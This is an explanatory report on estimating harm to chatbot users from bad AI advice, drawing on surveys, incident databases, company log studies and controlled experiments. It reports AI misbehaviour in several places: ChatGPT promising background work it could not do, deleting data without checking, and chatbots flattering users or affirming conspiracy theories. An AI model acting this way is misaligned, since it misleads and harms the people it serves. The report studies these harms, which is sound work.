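*Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), by the price-comparison service Uswitch, gives a national estimate from an online survey of 2,000 UK adults. The polling company Opinium ran the survey for Uswitch in July 2026. It asked the 837 people who had turned to AI for advice whether wrong advice from a chatbot had ever "caused a real problem". Of these, 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% were not sure.

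About 193 people said yes, or 23% of those who had sought such advice. Since 43% of UK adults had sought it, that corresponds to 9.8% of all adults. Uswitch multiplied this by an adult population of about 55 million to get roughly 5.4 million people. If the sample had been random, sampling error alone would give a range of about 4.7 to 6.1 million.

The AIID had about 1,780 incident numbers in October 2026, or one for about every 3,000 affected Britons. Merging three databases gives 9,001 incidents, or one for about every 600 affected Britons. These ratios are not reporting rates, because a yes in the poll is not equivalent to an entry in the AIID.

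| | A yes in the UK poll | An entry in the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A person, however many problems they had | An event, however many people it harmed |
| Place | United Kingdom | Any country |
| Systems | Chatbots | Any AI system |
| Evidence | The person's own answer | A public report and an editor's judgement |
| Smallest harm | Embarrassment or upset | More than ordinary friction |
| Deaths | Impossible | Included |

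The last row is a death that incident databases recorded but surveys could not, contrary to the usual assumption that surveys catch what databases miss. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) lists one record of the 16-year-old's death from the AIID and another from the OECD's monitor. Pollsters cannot interview someone who has died, and Opinium surveyed only adults.

The poll also counts minor harms. Of those who said yes, 30% reported embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship. A health scare may end with a doctor finding nothing wrong. Without the people who reported embarrassment or upset, about 3.8 million remain. If one in a thousand of them had a problem serious enough for the AIID (again an invented rate), Britain alone would have about 3,800 cases, more than twice as many as the AIID has numbered worldwide.

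That makes it very plausible that the databases miss most harm of this kind, but it does not show how many serious cases there are. Only about 135 of the people Opinium interviewed reported something other than embarrassment or upset. If one in a thousand such reports were serious, a group of 135 would usually include no serious case.

### Errors in both directions

Survey answers can be too low because harmed people say no, or too high because unharmed people say yes. Let *t* be the true share of users with a real problem from wrong advice, *s* the share of those users who say yes, and *f* the share of all other users who say yes. Then:

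share who say yes = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

The 23% in the UK poll is consistent with very different true shares, depending on *s* and *f*. All values in the first two columns are invented.

| Harmed users who say yes (*s*) | Other users who say yes (*f*) | True share harmed (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |
| 100% | 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |

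Harmed people may answer no because they never noticed the mistake or blamed themselves for it, which can also keep cases out of the databases. In the same poll, 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without checking it with anyone first, so nobody else had a chance to catch an error. Because the question says "ever", people also have to think back over several years, and small losses are easy to forget.

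People who weren't harmed may still say yes because "a real problem" has no fixed meaning. Hindsight can also make a chatbot's advice to accept a job look wrong if the job turns out badly, even if the advice was reasonable at the time and the person would have taken the job anyway. About 109 people (13%) were not sure, which suggests that many users can't easily judge what part the advice played.

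False positives distort survey results most when the harm is rare. Suppose that chatbot advice seriously injured one user in a thousand, and that 1% of the others reported an injury by mistake because they misread the question or ticked the wrong box. Out of 1,000 users, about 11 would report a serious injury, and ten of those reports would be wrong. Surveys are therefore better suited to measuring common, moderate harms than the severe ones that get the most press coverage.

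Unrepresentative respondents can also distort the results. People who join online survey panels probably use chatbots more than average, and weighting a sample to match the population's age and sex won't fully correct for that. This affects the 5.4 million estimate more than the 23% figure, which describes only people who already use AI for advice. The Human Line Project's respondents are a much more selective group, because people had no reason to look for its form until they suspected a chatbot of causing harm.

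More specific questions would remove some of the uncertainty. A pollster could ask only about the past 12 months, have each person describe their worst problem and what they lost because of it, and ask whether they would have acted differently without the chatbot. The pollster could also ask whether they reported the problem to the company, a regulator or anyone else. Opinium's published questions cover how far people trust chatbots and what secrets they share with them, but not whether people with a real problem ever reported it. The answers would give a direct estimate of how many cases go unreported. So far there are only comparisons with fraud and medicine.

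## What companies can see in their own usage data

A survey can count only the harms that people notice, remember and are willing to mention. The company that runs a chatbot can search the conversations, including those that only the user has seen. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Before she died, OpenAI may have held the only record of those thoughts besides her own.

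OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, have published figures from searches of their users' conversations. They found far more troubling conversations than there are entries in incident databases. But the figures mostly describe what a user or a chatbot wrote, and the companies rarely know whether anybody was hurt.

### Finding failures that nobody reported

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one way OpenAI looks for misaligned behavior in ChatGPT. AI models search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse, then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

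Some of the failures they found are self-inflicted harms that would probably never reach an incident database. One user asked for an Excel macro (a small program that automates a spreadsheet) to delete certain data, but worded the request ambiguously. ChatGPT gave them code that deleted entire rows, without checking what they meant or suggesting a backup, and the user wrote back that all their data was gone. Another user waited several hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background, although it couldn't.

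The AI models reviewed millions of conversations, but Sheahan gives examples and no rates, so we don't know how many people lost data this way. Human reviewers could not do the same job. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI has only a few people to read millions of messages, and that they are falling behind.

Outsiders can study a conversation only if somebody gives them the log. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the complete chats of a man named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness but became paranoid for about three weeks while using ChatGPT. The case had already been in the news, but Adler's analysis revealed previously unknown facts about it.

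### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what percentage of users show signs of three kinds of distress. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of users |
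|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several of these signs, so they do not add up to a total.

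To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review them, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. The company warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the results considerably. A system that finds most of the relevant conversations will also flag some irrelevant ones.

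Suppose 1,000 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector flags 800 of them and wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000. That is an error rate of less than one in a thousand among those other users, but nearly half of the 1,500 users flagged (0.15% of the total) are false positives. These numbers are invented. OpenAI does not state how often its flags are correct or what share of the relevant conversations they catch.

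The figures also cover a single week. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the total for a year would still be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million.

More importantly, the 0.15% is best read as a measure of exposure rather than harm, because it describes the state users were in, and ChatGPT may not have contributed to it. Suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

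#### How ChatGPT replied

OpenAI published less about the replies those users received. It estimated that, in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65%. It did not publish the rate itself, so the cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI did give absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed on what counted as a bad one only 71% to 77% of the time.

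A later update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes short notes that carry warning signs over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not give a new estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. According to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users in October 2026. If 0.15% of them still showed such signs in a given week, that would be 1.8 million people, but the share may have risen or fallen.

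### From 0.15% of users to 4 million inadequate replies

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots fail US users who seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as a failure if the chatbot encouraged or did not discourage such thoughts or behaviour. The table shows their calculation.

| Step | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January | 300 million in January, about 850 million in December |
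| US weekly users of all chatbots | About 34 million in January | About 243 million in December |
| Relevant conversations | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Assumed share with inadequate replies | 60% | 60% to July, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |
| Conversations with inadequate replies | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |

The researchers began with published counts of ChatGPT's users and assumed steady growth between those counts. About 18% of these users live in the US. To include other chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms, which was about 75% at first and about 60% by the end. For January 2024, this gives 140 million × 18% ÷ 75%, or about 34 million people in the US.

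Next, they assumed that 0.15% of US users had a relevant conversation each week. At that rate, an average of 51 million weekly users would have about 4 million such conversations a year, and an average of 154 million would have about 12 million.

For the last step, they estimated the share of inadequate replies from OpenAI's test results for whichever model ChatGPT used by default at the time. That share was much higher before August 2025, so roughly four-fifths of that year's 4 million inadequate replies fall in the first seven months.

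#### How far the totals can be trusted

The test results are the weakest part of the calculation, because OpenAI selected hard conversations for the tests. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

The number of relevant conversations is uncertain too. OpenAI's 0.15% counts users who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, which is different from seeking support. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that one person can have several such conversations and that a conversation lasting more than a week may count more than once. Their method also counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as two people. This may be why their December 2025 figure equals about seven in ten US residents.

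The estimate also uses a percentage that OpenAI published in October 2025 for both years and every chatbot, so the tripling of relevant conversations reflects only the growth in users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, the estimate would not show it.

#### More failures at a lower rate

By this estimate, inadequate replies rose by a factor of about 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled, so the rate per conversation fell to about 0.57 of its earlier level (1.7 ÷ 3). Mengesha and colleagues give 0.55 but print the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7. They classify the trend as "Mitigating", meaning that use is growing while each use becomes less harmful. After allowing for errors in their inputs, they gave this classification a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for no clear classification and 10% for a rising rate of harm.

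The decline is more believable than the totals, because the same error in both years would cancel out. But its size depends on how much ChatGPT improved. The assumed fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. In a separate comparison of 630 replies to difficult conversations, OpenAI's clinicians found that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than the earlier GPT-4o. If 52% is closer to the true improvement, the rate still fell, but by less.

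#### Why the gap is not a measure of undercounting

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AIID for cases that fitted their question and found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were about individual people. Of the other six, three were reports of safety tests and three described broader patterns, including OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts.

The gap between six individual cases and 4 million inadequate replies doesn't measure how many injuries went unrecorded, because an inadequate reply doesn't always lead to injury. Someone may ignore it, call a friend or feel better the next day, and the AIID would have no reason to include the conversation. A person can also come to harm after a good reply.

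To estimate the undercount, we would need to know how often an inadequate reply leads to an injury that would not otherwise have happened. If the rate were one in 10,000 (an invented figure), there would have been 400 injuries in 2025, and nearly all of them would be missing from the AIID. If it were one in a million, there would have been four, fewer than the number of individual cases already in the database. OpenAI's figures don't help us choose between these rates.

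### What 1.5 million Claude conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, comes closer to measuring harm because it looked for signs that people had acted on what the chatbot wrote. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on the consumer version of Claude.

To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool in which AI models read the conversations and researchers see statistics and summaries. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Other steps grouped similar conversations and summarised each group without quoting anyone at length.

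Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill or asking for advice does not count by itself. Because a chat rarely shows what somebody truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, then checked separately for signs that it had happened.

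| Type | What the model looked for | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude could lead the user to false beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions that involve their values to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

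The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figures are not shares of the conversations with severe potential. The figures correspond to about 720 and 270 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million.

#### Users who acted and regretted it

In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to partners, former partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many regretted it at once, writing that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Some recipients had blocked or rejected the sender, and some users described crying and blaming themselves.

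These cases fit the definition of self-inflicted AI harm well if the damage fell mostly on the sender. Incident databases are very unlikely to contain them, since journalists have little reason to report that someone sent an awkward message to an ex.

Another group of about 50 had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted accounts of reality that Claude had affirmed. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. The consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and isolation. Most of these users still believed the theory and expressed no regret, so they would probably answer no if a survey asked whether AI had ever harmed them.

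#### How common is it?

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, 48,000 with signs that reality distortion had happened, and 18,000 with signs of action distortion. This assumes that Claude's rates apply to other chatbots, which the researchers doubt because both the models and their users differ.

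The averages also hide large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A company that gained many programmers as customers could therefore report a falling average even if nothing had changed for people seeking marriage advice.

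The model's ratings are only approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. The first filter also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Because the study looked for a particular kind of influence, its rates leave out many ordinary self-inflicted harms, such as a deleted database.

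Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They could not establish why. New Claude models had recently come out, but people may also have become more open about their problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a falling rate, but they were measuring replies about self-harm and used another company's data, so the two findings do not conflict.

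### What the logs leave out

Most of the harm from bad advice happens after the chat, and a log includes it only if the user comes back and mentions it. Sheahan's reviewers learned about the lost spreadsheet data only because the user complained to ChatGPT. Someone who follows wrong advice about a medicine and ends up in hospital may never return to that conversation.

For this reason, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound. They examined each conversation separately, so they would also have missed a user who described the consequences in a new chat. If only one in ten people who regretted acting on Claude's output said so in the same conversation (an invented rate), the true figure for action distortion would be 0.18%, not 0.018%.

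Logs are more informative about harms caused by agents, because when an agent deletes a database, the session log records the deletion. But the log may not show whether the owner had a backup or lost a customer.

A company can also overlook harm in conversations it does have if it searches only for unhappy users. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share fell well below average only when people had acted and regretted it. OpenAI's method of looking for worsening moods would probably find the person who regretted a message, but could easily miss someone delighted by the false belief that they were a prophet.

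Relying on what users like can also affect the product. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned before one update that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI gave performance metrics more weight than the team's objections.

Logs cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A man who ends his marriage after Claude calls his wife "toxic" might have left her anyway. To find out, a company would have to compare similar users who received different replies and follow up with them, for example with a short survey a month later.

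### Companies choose what to publish

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the 0.15% figure against the original conversations, and the company decides what to release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents regular data on how often people use ChatGPT and for what, but there is no comparable series on users in distress or the replies they receive.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, found that they spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). In nearly half of the conversations in which a break reminder appeared, the teenager paused or stopped within five minutes. These figures are reassuring about time spent, but they don't measure harmful replies, which a vulnerable teenager could receive in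 the first minute.

On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published its own test results. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and that no alert reached the parent. OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work, because alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many alerts its system should have sent to real parents and how many it sent.

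Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic's study reported that potential disempowerment was rising in its own product and that users liked it. The researchers also released their rating instructions so that other companies could run the same analysis. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that over a million people a week may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT.

That openness can make a company look worse than its competitors. OpenAI's statement became one of the AIID's 12 matches for 2025, while Google had released no such figure for Gemini by May 2026. Anyone comparing the two companies' records might conclude that only ChatGPT has suicidal users. This gives a company a reason, besides the risk of lawsuits, to keep its figures private unless its competitors have to publish theirs too.

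## Experiments on users who rely on AI

Researchers can find out how users would have done without AI by randomly giving an AI tool to some people and not others, then comparing the two groups. If the group with AI does worse, the tool has harmed its users, even if none of them noticed.

Experiments on users who rely on AI have found losses of speed and skill, as well as clear benefits. Several of the newest experiments compare AI tools with each other and have no group working without AI, so the evidence is better for the models of 2024 and 2025 than for current ones.

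### Medical advice from models that knew the answer

In a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the public to assess medical problems. The researchers wrote ten scenarios with doctors, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). Some participants could consult a large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024). The others used whatever method they preferred, such as an internet search.

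*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that LLMs on their own identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

Any harm should be measured against the group that had no chatbot, rather than by that gap of 60 percentage points, because people without a chatbot would not have scored 94.9% either. Reuters reports that the chatbot users made no better decisions than that group, which would mean that the chatbots neither helped nor did damage. But Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots had worse results than a Google search, because of how the volunteers prompted them.

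Patients often don't know which details matter, and a doctor finds out by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. The 2024 models could already produce most of the answers, so a model with more medical knowledge would not necessarily help, but one that asks better questions might.

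Google Research has tested that idea. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had 802 US adults hold 866 conversations with either a plain chatbot or an agent built on the same model. The agent followed a fixed routine of gathering the patient's background and building a list of questions for the doctor. People benefited more from the agent, and the replies were safe and appropriate in all groups. A larger trial, *SymptomAI* (2026), randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of an AI symptom checker in the Fitbit app. Neither trial had a group without AI, so they can show which design works better but not whether users did better than they would have with a search engine.

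### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known example of an unnoticed loss comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

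Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers recorded their own hours, so they knew how long each task had taken. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, it would take 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe the same task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 ÷ 0.8), so the mistake is in the estimate of the time without AI, which nobody could observe.

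This result is out of date as a measure of speed. METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study were now 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the original developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

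METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger. Its progress report (METR, 2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially.

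A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two Anthropic models with each other but not with unaided work. Each participant had eight hours to make a program run faster using one of the models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

It is less clear whether developers have become better at judging their own speed. Respondents to a May 2026 survey thought AI had doubled the value of their work that March (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier misjudgement.

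#### Ten seconds lost on an easy question

People also misjudge much simpler tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 participants and 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. In one study, some people predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them alone or with an AI chatbot.

The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, too little to distinguish from zero in this sample. They had predicted their unaided time well but expected to need only 43 seconds with AI, when they actually needed 86. On the easier versions, people took about 70 seconds with AI and 60 without.

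Using AI did not correct the mistake. People who had done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, while people who had started without it chose it for 27.7%. Those who had started with AI also agreed more strongly that it was faster.

But people also reported less mental effort with AI, at 1.74 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.36 without it. It is reasonable to knowingly spend ten extra seconds to avoid thinking about arithmetic, but the participants mistakenly thought that using AI took no extra time.

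### Skills that users do not build

A person who finishes a task with AI can be less able to do later tasks without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

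The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way, the effect is fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. AI did not save a significant amount of time, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four of the 26 people without it did not.

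The largest difference was on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Developers need that skill to notice errors in AI-written code, so relying on AI could make later mistakes harder to detect.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
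| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts might have learned more whatever tool they had.

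Models released after GPT-4o (2024) have produced similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people in the US solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group. Exclusions may have left more of the weaker participants in the AI group, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a separate test of ability at the start. Among the 585 people in the second analysis, those who had used AI solved 71%, compared with 77% in the control group, a smaller gap of 0.20 standard deviations.

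Most of the loss was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

GPT-5 had the correct solutions in advance, so bad advice did not cause the loss. An incident editor who read the conversations would find accurate answers to the users' questions. The harm does not meet the definition of overreliance used here, because the users trusted the answers no more than their accuracy warranted.

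*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for coding agents. In the study, 54 students used GPT-4.1 to build a variation of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and half had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent group did better on the initial task but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When both groups had to extend their programs without the agent, they did about equally well, even though the agent group started from better code.

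AI can also improve skills if the user still does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students, where a GPT-4 maths tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. But in a newer trial with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a larger effect than any of the losses described here.

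### Flattering replies to people in a conflict

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

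The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about an imaginary dispute and saw either a flattering or a more critical AI reply. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter or not to.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group (1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship (0.49 points). The effects were larger for the imaginary disputes, at 62% and 28%. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments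 with 2,405 people and has the same conclusion.

The evidence for dependence is weaker than the title suggests, because the researchers asked people whether they would return to the chatbot but did not track whether they did. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people who complained to a loyal friend might have come away just as sure they were right.

Some of the harm would fall on other people. If a man decides not to apologise to his sister because a chatbot took his side, both of them are harmed, though she did not choose to use the chatbot. The harm to him is self-inflicted, and he is unlikely to report it because he thinks the advice was good. This is consistent with the thumbs-up ratings in Anthropic's usage data.

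### Harm that fails at the first stage

A harm cannot reach an incident database unless somebody notices it. A developer who believes that AI saved him 20% of his time has no reason to complain to the company, and would tell a pollster that the tool had helped. Better reporting forms and more willing journalists would help record only the harms that somebody has already noticed.

The slowdown experiment didn't yield a victim to report either. Tasks took longer on average with AI, but each task was done only once, so no one can tell whether AI delayed any particular one. An average over 246 tasks therefore can't meet the AI Incident Database's but-for test in any individual case.

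Users do sometimes notice a loss. The students who used the coding agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. The developers who learned Trio without AI also reported learning more than the AI group did. Users who notice a loss may therefore not complain if they think the convenience is worth it.

A gap between belief and performance also doesn't prove harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in law-school admission tests. In the first study, users overestimated their scores by about 4 points, but AI had still raised those scores by about 3 points compared with a normal baseline. Such a gap does show that people can't reliably tell whether AI is helping them, so their praise or lack of complaints is only weak evidence of its effects.

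### What short experiments can't settle

Participants in the Oxford study described symptoms from a scenario they had read rather than their own. A person with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic and leave out more details. The fraction experiments paid people the same whether or not they solved the problems, so some may have skipped questions they would have attempted in an exam.

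These experiments also lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. A loss of six percentage points could disappear by the next day or grow over years of daily use. Liu and colleagues are concerned that it could grow, but their data cannot show which would happen.

Results can also go out of date as models change. The Oxford study appeared in February 2026 but tested models from 2024, and the slowdown METR measured had probably become a speedup within a year. Findings about how people behave may stay valid longer than findings about how well a model performs. People who ask for answers instead of hints will get less practice however good the answers are, and a more capable model may make asking for them even more tempting.

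As people rely more on AI, researchers are also finding it harder to keep a control group from using it, which makes the effects of that reliance harder to measure. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot partly because they expected the same problem.

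Many of the measured losses are too small for an incident database. Ten wasted seconds and 19 extra minutes on a programming task are both ordinary delays. If 100 million people each lost ten seconds a day (an invented number), the total would be about 278,000 hours a day, yet an editor would have no incident to record. It is sensible for the database to leave such losses out, but its lack of entries is then no evidence of how common or large they are.

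### When the average improves and some users lose

An average benefit can hide harm to some participants. If 40% of people judge a medical problem correctly without a chatbot and 50% do so with one, the chatbot may have helped 10% of people and misled nobody. Or it may have helped 30% and misled 20% who would have been right on their own. An experiment that compares two separate groups would give the same result in both cases.

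The two percentages limit the share of people whom AI could have misled. Let *a* be the share who are right without AI and *b* the share who are right with it. The share misled is at least *a* − *b* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*. In the example, the range is 0% to 40%. In the second fraction experiment, where *a* was 77% and *b* was 71%, earlier use of AI made between 6% and 29% of the final answers wrong, ignoring sampling error.

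Researchers can narrow this range by recording a person's own answer before showing them the AI's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers 736 paired decisions from 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. The doctors did not know that the model would be wrong on some questions. The model's help made them more accurate on average, but it misled some of them when its answer was wrong.

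In a clinic, those mistakes would be third-party harms because they would hurt patients. A patient who consults the same model at home would bear the harm themselves, and would usually have less medical knowledge to help them spot a wrong answer. If most such patients benefit, withdrawing the model would do more harm than good on average, but the misled patients would still be injured, and their injuries would still be hard to find.

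## Reporting rules and how they treat harm to users

Several governments now require AI companies to report certain incidents. Most of these rules apply to dangerous models or to systems that make decisions about other people, so they usually don't cover harm to a chatbot user.

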